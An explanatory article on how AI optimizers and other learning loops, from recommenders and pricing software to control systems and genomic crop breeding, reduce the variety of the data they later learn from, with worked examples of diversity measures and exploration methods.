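# How AI Optimizers Reduce the Diversity of the Data They Later Learn From

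## What the loop is and how variety is measured

Many AI systems learn from data that they helped to produce. A shop's recommendation software learns from purchases, some of which its earlier recommendations prompted. A hospital's risk model learns from patient records that were shaped in part by doctors acting on its warnings. These systems are optimizers, meaning they choose actions or outputs to raise some score, such as sales or prediction accuracy. Their developers then update them on the results. The source process is whatever supplies the data, such as shoppers, patients, a herd of cattle or another model. If an optimizer makes its source process more uniform, the next round of data contains fewer differences for the system to learn from.

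The loop has four steps. Developers train a model on data from the source process. The model acts by predicting, recommending, pricing or writing. The source process changes in response. The developers then retrain the model on the changed data and deploy it again. Researchers call a model's effect on its own data performative prediction. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes retraining as the one way of coping with this effect that is always available.

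The suggestion bar on a phone keyboard is an everyday example of the loop. In *Predictive text encourages predictable writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had people write captions for photographs under three conditions, listed by Harvard SEAS in *predictive text systems change what we write*: suggestions hidden, three next words always shown, and suggestions shown only when the system had high confidence. Captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer words that the system had not predicted. This experiment covers the second and third steps. For the fourth step, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, describe how Google trains the next-word models in its Gboard keyboard on what users type. Neither work follows a single keyboard through the whole loop, so it remains an inference that such a keyboard's suggestions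 become less varied over the years.

Some or all of the four steps occur in seven kinds of system. Adaptive controllers and price-setting software can hold a target so steady that their records no longer show how it responds to their actions. Crop and livestock breeders pick the best performers as parents, and each round uses up some of the genetic differences that the next round depends on. Hospital risk models prompt treatment that prevents the predicted event, so the records make dangerous cases look safe. Recommender systems retrain on choices that their own rankings influenced. Generative models train on text and images from earlier models and can lose rare material first and then quality, which is called model collapse. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely, so the model's attempts can converge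 on a few approaches. Chatbots learn from people who have already picked up phrases and opinions from chatbots.

### How variety disappears

Selection is the simplest way to lose variety, because the system keeps its winners and gathers no more data on the rest. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) give three examples in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*: a hiring algorithm receives data on the skills of people the firm hired, a lending algorithm on the repayments of approved borrowers, and a policing algorithm on crime in the neighbourhoods that officers patrolled. The rejected applicants may still vary as much as before, but the data leaves them out. In breeding, the population itself narrows, because an animal that the breeder passes over leaves no offspring. A bank can repair its records by lending to a few applicants it would normally refuse, but a breeder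 who has lost a gene variant needs stock from elsewhere.

Variety can also shrink through sampling error, even when nobody prefers one item over another. Suppose one phrase in every thousand in a body of text is a particular regional idiom. A random sample of 1,000 phrases misses it with probability 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. A model that learns only from a sample that misses the idiom will hardly ever produce it, so the next sample, which comes from the model, will almost certainly lack it too. With a sample of 5,000 phrases, the chance of a miss falls below one percent, so larger samples slow the loss. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) treats the disappearance of rare items as weak evidence for any particular theory of why models degrade, because any sampling process would produce it.

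People also change their behaviour. Pagan and colleagues cite news recommenders, which can shift the political opinions of the readers whose clicks they later learn from. Other people stop using the product. Speech-recognition products have worked worse for non-native speakers, and if those speakers give up on them, developers receive recordings only from native speakers and the next model can become even less accurate for non-native speakers. Developers may find this hard to notice because they can't count errors for people who have left.

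Intervention is the fourth route. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Clinicians see the warning and give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays stable. The records now show a high-risk patient whose blood pressure never dropped, so the model seems to have overestimated the danger. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe the opposite case, in which a model's bleak prediction about the risk of death can lead a team to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. Self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions damage the data in a similar way. If nearly all the flagged patients recover, or nearly all die, the records no longer show how they would have fared without the prediction.

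These routes often operate together. A recommender selects what to show and also changes what people like.

### Four measures

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is a suitable measure of variety for quantities such as temperature or price. Five readings of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees have a mean of 20 and a variance of (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 2. After someone fits a thermostat, the readings might be 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21, with a variance of 0.4.

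Words, songs and diagnoses have no mean, so researchers usually use entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible outcomes. The formula, in bits, is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome. Four songs that are equally likely to play next have an entropy of 2 bits. If one song takes 70 percent of the plays and the other three take 10 percent each, entropy drops to about 1.36 bits. It reaches zero when one song is certain to play. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an "effective number" of songs, a calculation ecologists also use for species. The effective number is 4 in the even case and about 2.6 in the uneven one.

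Entropy gives little weight to very rare cases, which are usually the first to disappear. Tail coverage measures the share of rare cases that still appear. If a catalogue has 200 seldom-played songs and the retrained recommender still suggests 150 of them, tail coverage is 75 percent. The figure depends on which cases the analyst counts as rare.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, measures concentration. It is the sum of the absolute differences between every pair of items, counting each pair in both orders, divided by 2n² times the mean, where n is the number of items. Four songs with ten plays each have a Gini of 0. With 37, 1, 1 and 1 plays, the differences add up to 216, the divisor is 2 × 16 × 10 = 320, and the Gini is 0.675. If one song had all 40 plays, the Gini would be 0.75, the highest possible for four songs. The maximum for n items is (n − 1)/n,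 which is close to 1 only in a large catalogue.

Average accuracy is a poor substitute for any of these. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) repeatedly retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in an open loop on generated text. Over the first three rounds, the entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed set of examples fell from 3.48 to 2.12. Its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text, improved from 30.9 to 25.2 over the same rounds, but had risen to 208 by the tenth. Recommenders can also lose variety while their accuracy barely changes. In one experiment in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026), training cut the number of different products ranked first from 1,317 to 837, while the overall hit rate went from 0.0851 to 0.0843.

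All four measures have limitations. Entropy and the Gini coefficient ignore how similar the items are, so they give four nearly identical pop songs the same score as four songs from different continents. Comparisons between systems also need a baseline, because two models that both answer easy questions correctly will agree often, even if neither influenced the other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that whether models are judged too similar can depend on how much agreement the analyst expects from independent models, and on which models and questions the analyst includes.

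### Within one person and across a population

A recommender can make each person's listening more varied while making the population's listening less varied. Suppose four listeners each play a different song ten times. Each listener's entropy is 0 bits, but the entropy of all forty plays together is 2 bits because they are spread evenly over four songs. If a recommender then leads everyone to split their plays evenly between the same two songs, each listener's entropy rises to 1 bit, while the population's falls to 1 bit because the other two songs no longer appear in the data.

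*Social Physics* (2026) calls this the "diversity paradox" and presents it as a known effect of recommender systems. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, are more doubtful. They simulated two years of monthly retraining on Amazon purchases and Last.fm music listening histories, and varied how often people took the recommendations. With one recommender on the Amazon data, the Gini coefficient for the whole population was 0.71 when nobody took them and 0.95 when everybody always did. Individual variety was often higher at the end of the runs in which people relied more on the recommender, but within any single run it fell month after month. They attribute the paradox largely to comparing only the end points of the runs.

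The recommender may not be responsible for all of the decline within runs, because the decline appeared regardless of the adoption rate and the simulated users' unaided choices already leaned towards popular and familiar items. The individual Gini coefficient is also limited because it covers only the items that a person has consumed. In the four-song example, it would be 0 both before and after, since a listener who plays one song and a listener who plays two songs equally both have perfectly even consumption.

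The same distinction applies to language models. A chatbot may give ten different answers when one user asks a question ten times, but draw on the same ten for every user. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also examines variety between models, which the experiment creates by dividing a fixed body of training text among several of them.

### Which differences were worth keeping

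Reducing variation is often the goal, as it is with a thermostat. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, imagined a buyer comparing two water baths. With the better bath, the buyer can't tell from the temperature record what heat and cold reached it. Ashby also saw a drawback. A thermostat responds to errors in the same temperature that it holds steady, so the better it works, the less information it receives. In practice, small errors get through, and the thermostat uses them to prevent large ones.

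Factories also openly pursue uniformity, and there it can make learning easier by removing noise that hides real changes. In *How and Why SPC Works*, a guide to statistical process control for wood-products firms, Leavengood and Reeb (1999) separate common-cause variation, which is ordinary in any process, from special-cause variation, which signals that something has changed. Their example is a machine that cuts parts to an average width of 2.542 inches with a standard deviation of 0.002. About 99.7 percent of parts then fall between 2.536 and 2.548 inches, so a part of 2.546 inches is unremarkable. If the firm halves the standard deviation, the limits tighten to 2.539 and 2.545, and a part of that width becomes a reason to inspect the machine.

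Later learning depends on informative variation, meaning differences in the data that distinguish competing hypotheses. Suppose the question is whether a symptom is dangerous or harmless. If doctors successfully treat every patient who has it, the records fit both hypotheses equally well, and another thousand like them will not help. A few untreated patients would settle the question, although withholding treatment may be indefensible. Typing errors would raise the entropy of the records without helping to answer it. The statistician George Box drew the practical conclusion for industry in *Evolutionary Operation* (1957), which proposed running factories to produce both the product and information on how to improve it.

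### One pattern or several

Several authors have connected some of these fields. *Social Physics* groups recommender loops with the collapse of generative models. Based on experiments with small language models and an image classifier, Zhang regards hidden narrowing as a recurring phase of systems that learn iteratively. *Culture in the Code* (2026) compares AI to forestry that destroyed diversity "dismissed as noise", but offers no measurements. Nobody has established that all seven cases follow a common law, so treating them as one pattern is a proposal that has to be tested case by case.

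Some evidence suggests that the loop does not always reduce variety. *Between-User Collapse Under Popularity-Biased Feedback* (2026) derives a boundary beyond which the differences between a recommender's users collapse, and in its experiments, deployable settings are far from that boundary. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) finds that retraining can make a model both more useful and more biased, and gives conditions under which the bias stays bounded.

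Hardt's deeper objection is that retraining can recover differences that the first model missed. Suppose that a video's watch time depends partly on its quality and partly on the platform's own prediction, because the platform promotes what it expects to do well. Let two videos have qualities of 1 and 3, let watch time equal quality plus half the prediction, and let the first model wrongly predict 4 for both. Retraining gives predictions of 3 and 5, then 2.5 and 5.5, and eventually 2 and 6. The loop exaggerates the gap in quality, but the first model had missed the gap entirely. Hardt proves that retraining finds such a "stable signal" even when the model's influence is much stronger, provided that the developers add a suitable penalty on large predictions. The proof also assumes that deployment never removes any type of case from the data entirely, which selection and sampling error can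 do.

A system fits the pattern only if the optimizer caused the fall in variety and the missing differences would have changed what the next model learned. The caption experiment meets the first condition, since hiding the suggestions brought back the unexpected words. Whether a keyboard would have learned anything useful from those words is still unknown.

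## Controllers and price-setters that stop learning

Pricing software and automatic controllers can make their own actions less varied. A seller who settles on one price no longer finds out what customers would do at other prices, even if the customers stay the same. Mathematicians have worked out when this stops a seller from learning and how much it costs to prevent, so the theory is clearer here than in the other six cases.

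The trouble starts with certainty equivalence, a common method in which the seller or controller estimates how the system responds, acts as if the estimate were true, and repeats both steps as new data arrive. Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, note that separating estimation from control makes the design much simpler. Many firms do something similar. Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, cite a 2003 Boston Consulting Group report finding that pricing executives usually don't experiment. They add that banks often keep the interest rate on a consumer loan fixed for long periods.

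### A wrong model that predicts correctly

Suppose that average demand for a product in each period is 10 minus the price. Revenue at price p is then p(10 − p), which is highest at a price of 5, where the seller earns 25. The seller doesn't know this and tries two prices. At a price of 2 the seller happens to sell 9 units, one more than average, and at a price of 4 sells 6. The straight line through these two points is 12 − 1.5p. If that were the true demand, revenue would be p(12 − 1.5p), which is highest at a price of 4. The seller therefore charges 4, sells 6 units as expected and earns 24. Because sales match the estimate, the seller sees no reason to change the price and keeps earning 1 less per period than it would at a price of 5.

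More sales data at that price can't reveal the error, because any demand line a − bp with a − 4b = 6 predicts sales of 6 at a price of 4. The true line, 10 − p, meets this condition, and so do the seller's line, 12 − 1.5p, and others such as 14 − 2p. A single period at a price of 5 would give some evidence, because the true line predicts sales of 5 there and the seller's line predicts 4.5.

A price of 4 is only one example. For any price p, the line with intercept 2(10 − p) and slope −(10 − p)/p correctly predicts demand at p and also recommends charging p. At a price of 6, for example, the line is 8 − ⅔p. Den Boer and Zwart (2014) call such self-confirming models "indeterminate equilibria" in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*. There are infinitely many, and all but the true one lead to the wrong price.

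Real sales also vary by chance, which would move the seller's estimates and prices around at first, but this movement may not be enough to reveal the truth. In 1976 Anderson and Taylor simulated a similar problem, in which a doctor adjusts a drug dose to hold a patient's response at a target. They concluded that repeatedly fitting a line and using it to choose the next dose would work. Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, proved that for some systems the dose has a positive probability of settling at the wrong level.

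Den Boer and Zwart adapted the proof to pricing. With linear demand and normally distributed noise, there is a positive probability that the seller charges the highest permitted price in every period from the third onwards. They concede that this probability may be very small, and that a manager who saw it happen would raise the ceiling. But their simulations suggest that prices can also settle inside the permitted range, and that the price they settle on differs from the best one with probability one.

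A more sophisticated seller can get stuck too. Keskin and Zeevi describe their earlier work with Harrison on a Bayesian seller, who knows that one of two demand curves is true and updates the probability of each after every sale. If the curves cross at one price, sales at that price are equally likely under both. A seller who always charges the price that currently looks best may end up charging that one and learn nothing more.

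### What learning costs

The seller needs different prices to estimate the slope of demand. If the random part of sales has variance σ², the variance of the estimated slope is

σ² / Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²,

where pᵢ is the price in period i and p̄ is the average price. The formula is exact when the seller fixes the prices in advance. Suppose σ² is 1 and the seller spends 50 periods at 4.5 and 50 at 5.5. The squared deviations add up to 25, so the slope has a variance of 0.04 and a standard error of 0.2. With prices of 4.9 and 5.1 the sum is only 1, and the standard error is 1, as large as the slope itself. If the price never changes, the sum is zero and the seller can't estimate the slope at all.

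Moving the price costs money, however. At 5 + d or 5 − d the seller earns 25 − d², so T periods of experiments at these two prices cost Td². They also bring the variance of the slope down to σ²/(Td²). An error of e in the slope moves the recommended price by about 2.5e in this example, and the loss in each later period is the square of the error in price. If the seller uses the estimate for another T periods, the expected loss over those periods is about 6.25σ²/d². The total cost is therefore roughly

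Td² + 6.25σ²/d².

Larger experiments increase the first term and reduce the second. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, at d² = 2.5σ/√T, where it is 5σ√T. With σ = 1 and T = 10,000, the seller should move the price by about 0.16 in each direction and will lose about 500 in total. A seller stuck at a price of 4 would lose 20,000 over the same 20,000 periods. With 100 times as many periods, learning costs 10 times as much, so the cost per period approaches zero as T grows.

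This calculation covers only one simple plan, but Keskin and Zeevi prove that under any pricing method, the seller's worst-case loss grows at least on the order of √T. A seller who stays close to the best price loses little but also learns little, because both the loss and the information in the sales records depend on how far prices have been from that price. Loss grows in proportion to T under plain certainty equivalence, which can stop learning too early, and also when a seller keeps experimenting in a fixed share of periods.

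The pace of experimentation also matters between these extremes. In simulations by Keskin and Zeevi, losses grew as √T when the method forced the sum of squared price deviations to grow at least as fast as √t, where t is the number of periods so far. Losses grew faster, as T^0.64, when the required rate was lowered to t^0.25, and as T^0.70 when it was raised to t^0.75.

A shop with several products must also vary its prices in different directions. If a café always raises the prices of tea and coffee together, it can't use its records to separate the effects of the two prices. Keskin and Zeevi therefore treat each product's price as one dimension of a space and have the seller make successive price changes at right angles to one another.

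### Controlled variance pricing

The method of den Boer and Zwart adds one rule to certainty equivalence. The seller charges the price that looks best, unless it falls within a "taboo interval" around the average of all past prices. In that case the seller picks the best price outside the interval. The interval narrows over time, at a rate that keeps the variance of past prices above a chosen minimum.

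Under one permitted setting of the method, the interval extends about 0.22 on either side of the average after 100 periods. The seller stuck at 4 would then have to charge at most 3.78 or at least 4.22. At 4.22 the seller's line predicts sales of 5.67, but customers buy 5.78 on average, and repeated gaps like this lead the seller to correct the slope. After 10,000 periods the interval extends only 0.07 on either side, so a seller who has found the best price loses very little. Den Boer and Zwart prove that prices converge to the best price and that the total loss grows only slightly faster than √T.

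Den Boer and Zwart also compared controlled variance pricing with a method that reserves certain periods for fixed test prices. They used six types of demand, with 10,000 randomly generated demand curves for each. After 1,000 periods, controlled variance pricing had lost less revenue on five of the six types. On linear demand with normally distributed noise, the type in the example above, it lost about 2.6 percent of revenue, while the best version of the other method lost 1.5 percent. The comparison isn't conclusive, because they did not tune the other method's test prices.

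All these results assume a seller without competitors and a demand curve that never shifts. A real market may push a seller off a bad price by accident, but it may also make the results of an old experiment useless.

### Feedback that hides the system

Engineers face the same problem with machines. They often model a system as

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ.

For a heated and cooled room, x is the deviation from the target temperature, u is the amount of heating or cooling, and w is a random disturbance, such as an open door. A is the share of a deviation that would remain after one step without heating or cooling, and B is the strength of the equipment. In larger systems, A and B are matrices. The standard goal, called the linear quadratic regulator, is to minimize the average weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. If the engineer knows A and B, the best policy is a fixed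 feedback rule, u = Kx.

Under that rule, the system becomes xₜ₊₁ = (A + BK)xₜ + wₜ, so one can estimate only the sum A + BK from the data. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026) point out in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* that no amount of such data can distinguish two models with the same sum.

Suppose deviations and effort have equal weight, and the controller's model has A = 1 and B = 1.5. The best rule for that model is K = −0.5, which it predicts will leave a quarter of each deviation at the next step (1 − 0.75 = 0.25). The actual room has A = 0.35 and B = 0.2, but the same rule also leaves a quarter there (0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25), so the prediction is right every time. However, the best rule for this room is K ≈ −0.08, and the controller's average combined penalty for deviations and effort is about 18 percent higher than necessary.

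The heating in this room is always exactly −0.5 times the temperature deviation, so the engineer never sees the same deviation followed by a different amount of heating. The temperature record therefore lacks informative variation, though it may look varied because disturbances keep moving the temperature.

Polderman (1986), in *On the Necessity of Identifying the True Parameter*, showed that an engineer usually cannot find the right rule without finding the true model, even though many different models have the same best rule. The proof covers systems without noise. In general, only the true model both fits the data produced by its own rule and recommends the best rule for the real system. The exceptions in discrete time require a singular A, which in the one-dimensional case means A = 0, so that deviations vanish by themselves after one step.

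Control engineers therefore look for persistent excitation, meaning inputs that keep varying enough, and in enough directions, to reveal the unknown parameters. They usually achieve it by adding small random changes to the input u. As Pronzato (2008) explains in *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems*, each input then has to both improve the estimate and produce a good result now. Engineers call this dual control, and finding the ideal balance is computationally intractable in general.

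Simple schemes still do well. *Minimal Expected Regret in Linear Quadratic Control* (Jedra and Proutiere, 2021) presents an algorithm that adds noise with variance proportional to 1/√t, the same rate as for d² in the pricing example. When both A and B are unknown, the total loss again grows roughly as √T. Simchowitz and Foster proved in 2020 that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

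Random noise is wasteful, though, because it also explores directions in which normal operation already provides enough data. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (Bartos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead lowers the penalty on states and inputs about which the controller has little data. This method has the same √T guarantee and learned more efficiently than random noise in simulations of an aircraft and a drone.

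Exploration may also be unsafe or beyond what the motors and valves can do. This is a particular problem for methods that need exploration just to keep the machine stable. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (Fisher and Annaswamy, 2026) separates stabilizing the system from learning its parameters, for a certain class of systems. Its controller keeps the system stable without any added signal, and the method adds sine waves to the input only to learn the parameters.

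### When normal operation is informative enough

Sometimes a controller needs no deliberate experiments because part of the system is already known. Suppose the engineer of the room above knows from the manufacturer that B is 0.2. In the data, a quarter of each deviation remains under K = −0.5, so A must be 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.35. The random disturbances supply all the variation the engineer needs. Jedra and Proutiere prove that the loss grows only as log T if A is the only unknown. The same holds if B is the only unknown, provided the best K has full rank, which in this room means that K isn't zero. For T = 10,000, √T is 100, while the natural logarithm of T is about 9.

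A seller can benefit in the same way from knowing demand at one price. A bank that has charged the same interest rate for years has a good idea of how many customers accept it. Charging any other rate, including the best one, then gives the bank information about the slope of demand, so earning and learning no longer conflict. Keskin and Zeevi prove that this reduces the lowest achievable loss from order √T to order log T, as long as the old price isn't itself the best one. The bank still needs a rule that moves it away from the old rate. In the pricing example, a seller who knows for certain that demand is 6 at a price of 4 could still believe that demand follows the line 12 − 1.5p and stay at 4. In a simulation over a million periods, the loss grew steadily under plain certainty equivalence but only logarithmically under a version with forced deviations.

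Some errors in a model do no harm. Den Boer and Zwart observe that if the goal is to hold a known target, every self-confirming model leads to the right action. For example, a thermostat can have a wrong model of its heater and still keep the room at 20 degrees. This helps explain why Lai and Robbins could repair the drug-dose rule with a cumulative loss of only order log T. A seller has no such target, because the seller must also learn the level of demand at the best price.

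Vignola and colleagues, extending a 2026 result by Liu, make this distinction precise. They call an error "invisible" if it doesn't change the data produced under the best rule, and "harmless" if it has no appreciable effect on how well the rule derived from the controller's model performs. If every invisible error is harmless, certainty equivalence with a short warm-up of random inputs has an expected loss that grows no faster than (log T)². They also prove that if some invisible error is harmful, every method has losses of order √T on at least one system close to the one being controlled.

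In the room example, if energy is free, the best rule cancels each deviation completely, with K = −A/B = −0.35/0.2 = −1.75. A model with A = 0.7 and B = 0.4 fits the resulting data equally well and leads to the same rule, so the controller does not need to distinguish the two models. If energy has a cost, the models lead to different rules, and the controller has to experiment to distinguish them.

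Prior knowledge can also be slightly wrong. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (Lee, Rantzer and Matni, 2024) studies controllers that start with an approximate description of the system's structure, estimated from data on related systems. A good approximation greatly reduces the exploration needed early on. But its remaining error adds a loss that grows in proportion to the number of time steps, T, so a controller that learns from scratch can eventually perform better. To avoid this loss, the controller must keep revising the assumed structure as well as the parameters within it.

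## Breeding programmes that use up genetic variation

Plant and animal breeders can select only among the genetic differences that remain in their stock, whereas a seller who has stopped learning can still try another price. In 1970, southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, destroyed about 15 percent of the US corn crop, a famous warning about losing genetic variation. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the cost at $1.0 billion, or at least $6 billion in 2015 money.

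The crop was vulnerable because of a shortcut in seed production. Seed firms produce hybrid corn seed by planting two inbred lines in neighbouring rows and crossing them. To keep the seed-bearing plants from pollinating themselves, workers used to remove their pollen-producing tassels by hand. Texas male-sterile cytoplasm made this unnecessary because it stopped those plants from making fertile pollen. Cytoplasm is the material around a cell's nucleus, and corn plants inherit its few genes from the mother, so every hybrid seed from such a mother had the Texas type too, whatever its father.

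In MPR's *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984), Don Duvick, the chief corn breeder at Pioneer Hi-Bred, said breeders had not known that Texas cytoplasm also made plants susceptible to the blight. By 1970 most hybrid seed contained this cytoplasm, which by a common estimate covered about 85 percent of the national corn acreage. According to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*, the blight was a minor disease in the United States until 1969. Then a new strain, race T, began to attack plants with Texas cytoplasm. Bruns notes that scientists had discovered it in the Philippines in 1961.

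Farmers had planted hybrids that came from many inbred lines and therefore differed genetically, as Art Hooker pointed out in a spring 1970 statement quoted in AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*. Hooker was one of three University of Illinois scientists who traced the problem to the cytoplasm. A measure of variety that covered only the genes in the nucleus would not have detected the danger.

Plant pathologists in Wisconsin had already linked Texas cytoplasm to susceptibility while studying another disease, yellow leaf blight. UW–Madison Plant Pathology's *History No. 2 Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn csm T Visual* (2025) recounts that they noticed the female plants in crossing fields were badly blighted and the males were not. They then planted inbreds that were identical except for their cytoplasm, and only those with the Texas type were susceptible. They could make this comparison because some corn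 without Texas cytoplasm still existed.

The same reserve let the industry recover quickly. Seed firms went back to stocks that needed detasselling by hand. These hybrids did not perform as well but resisted the disease, according to NDSU's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects*. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) puts the loss at about 16 percent of the crop and notes that the epidemic lasted only one year.

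### Two kinds of harm

The National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, investigated the epidemic and concluded in *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972) that most major American crops were genetically uniform and therefore vulnerable. The Sun's *Tarnished Gold* quotes the Academy's observation that much of the genetic narrowing in hybrid corn happened before 1960 and that all the serious widespread corn epidemics came afterwards. The Academy called this correlation in time "possibly not accidental".

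Uniformity can leave breeders with too little variation to improve the crop or herd. It can also cause everything to fail at once, as in 1970. Computer scientists have borrowed the farming term "monoculture" and speak of "algorithmic monoculture" when many organizations rely on the same model.

Either harm can occur without the other. If every farmer plants one variety while breeders keep thousands in storage, a disease can ruin a harvest, but breeders can still develop a resistant replacement. A herd may escape disease for decades while its owner finds it increasingly hard to raise milk yield. The blight did the first kind of harm. Seed firms chose Texas cytoplasm to save labour, not because a model had learned that it raised yields, so the blight is a poor example of a learning loop and modern breeding is a better one.

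### Genomic selection as a learning loop

Breeders have traditionally selected parents by measuring performance. In genomic selection, they use a statistical model to predict performance from DNA, so they can choose parents much earlier.

Breeders begin with a training population, such as several hundred lines of corn. They measure each line's yield in field trials and read its DNA at thousands of markers, which are places where individuals of the species commonly differ. A model then estimates how much each marker adds to or subtracts from yield. Suppose it assigns three markers effects of +3, +1 and −2 per copy. A seedling with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third has a predicted value of 7. A seedling with one copy of the first, two of the second and one of the third has a predicted value of 3.

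The breeder reads the DNA of a new batch of seedlings, crosses those with the highest predicted values and discards most of the others. The offspring become the next candidates, and the breeder grows some of them in trials and adds the results to the training data. The model's predictions therefore help determine which plants are available for its later training data.

Most markers don't affect yield themselves. They are useful because they lie near genes that do, and parents usually pass on neighbouring pieces of DNA together. Each generation reshuffles some of these pieces, so a marker can gradually lose its connection to the gene. A model would therefore become outdated even if the breeder selected parents at random.

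Breeders often can't retrain a model as fast as they select plants with it. *Rapid cycling genomic selection in maize landraces* (Rivera-Poulsen, Polzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that corn breeders can produce three generations a year. But producing inbred lines and testing them in the field takes at least three growing seasons. By the time the new measurements arrive, the breeder may already have selected more generations with the old model.

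### Why gains shrink

Breeders predict the gain from one cycle of selection with the formula

R = i × r × σ.

Here i, the selection intensity, is how far the chosen parents exceed the average candidate, on average, in standard deviations of the score used to choose them. If the breeder keeps the top 10 percent, i is 1.755. The accuracy, r, is the correlation between predicted and true breeding values. The standard deviation of the candidates' true breeding values, σ, measures their useful genetic variation.

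Suppose accuracy is 0.7 and σ is 10 kilograms. Selecting the top 10 percent then raises the average of the next generation by 1.755 × 0.7 × 10, or about 12.3 kilograms. If accuracy falls to 0.5 and σ to 7 kilograms, a drop of about 30 percent in each, the gain halves to about 6.1 kilograms. If both fall by the same proportions again, the gain drops to about 3.1 kilograms.

The two quantities often fall together because the variation caused by weather, soil and measurement error does not shrink along with genetic variation. With a σ of 10, the genetic variance is 100. If the other influences on yield also have a variance of 100, genes account for half the variance in yield. With a σ of 7, the genetic variance is 49, and genes account for 49/149, or about a third. Each field trial then contains less genetic variation and just as much noise, so the same number of trials produces a less accurate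 model.

Some of the fall in σ is temporary. Selection makes good gene variants less likely to occur together than they would by chance, which reduces the differences between candidates. Breeders call this the Bulmer effect. Suppose two genes each have a good variant worth one point and a bad one worth nothing, and four types of inbred plant are equally common, with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0. The variance of the scores is 0.5. If the breeder discards the plants that score 0, each good variant is present in two-thirds of the remaining plants. The variance would be 0.44 if the variants were distributed independently, but it is only 0.22, because every plant that lacks one good variant has the other.

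No variant has disappeared in this example. If the breeder stopped selecting, reshuffling over later generations would break up the pattern and bring back the hidden variation. But if no parent carries a variant, only a new mutation can restore it in a closed population.

### Three cycles of corn

Rivera-Poulsen and colleagues tested the loop on a landrace, a traditional farm variety that is more diverse than modern corn but yields less. They trained a model on 419 inbred lines from two European landraces. They chose nine founders from the 203 lines of one landrace, Petkuser Ferdinand Rot, and then carried out two further rounds of selection, each with about 1,000 candidates. They selected for higher whole-plant yield while trying to keep height and flowering time steady. Finally, they grew lines from every stage together in seven field environments.

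| Stage | Yield (100 kg per hectare) | Accuracy of original model | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 169.0 | 0.67–0.69 | – |
| After one cycle | 179.5 | 0.40 | – |
| After two cycles | 182.5 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| After three cycles | 185.5 | 0.49 | up to 0.72 |

Yield rose by about 6 percent in the first cycle and about 2 percent in each of the next two. The landrace's shortfall compared with commercial hybrids shrank from 23 to 16 percent. Retraining came only after the experiment, so it did not contribute to these gains, but it did improve predictions. A model trained on 70 lines from the first cycle predicted second-cycle yields with an accuracy of 0.51, compared with 0.30 for the model trained on the original 419 lines. The benefit of recent data may be smaller in practice, because the old and new lines grew in the same environments.

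The landrace's estimated genetic variance for yield rose from 47 to 87 after the first cycle, stayed there after the second and fell to 43 after the third, so the experiment does not show that the landrace was running out of variation. Rivera-Poulsen and colleagues attribute the rise partly to chance in sampling and suggest that removing harmful variants may also have allowed other genes to show their effects. The variance of the model's predictions fell sharply, so the predictions became more alike even though the candidates still differed. The researchers think this partly explains the smaller gains in later cycles, and they attribute it to strong selection combined with the small number of founders. They studied one landrace without repeating the experiment, and the accuracy estimates are imprecise, especially for the third cycle.

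### Longer runs in simulation

Nobody has published a replicated field experiment long enough to show the long-term effects of repeated genomic selection, so most of the evidence comes from simulations. *Dynamics of long-term genomic selection* (Jannink, 2010) cites one by Muir in which prediction accuracy fell much faster when the predictions determined which animals bred than when the animals mated at random. The ordinary reshuffling of genes happens in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. However, selection can reduce accuracy in more than one way, and the comparison does not show how much of the decline came from lost genetic variation.

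Jannink simulated a barley programme that began with the DNA of 192 real breeding lines and kept 20 of 200 candidates in each cycle. Gains from genomic selection were fast at first but almost stopped after about 12 cycles. The population had lost many favourable variants, particularly rare ones that no marker tracked well. By the end of 20 seasons, traditional selection on measured performance was producing faster gains, though it had completed only half as many cycles.

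Jannink gave more weight to rare favourable variants so that breeders would make them more common before they were lost. This raised the final gain by 22 percent on average and reduced gain only slightly in the early cycles. The simulation assumed that rare variants had larger effects, which favoured the method, but the benefit was still 14 percent without that assumption.

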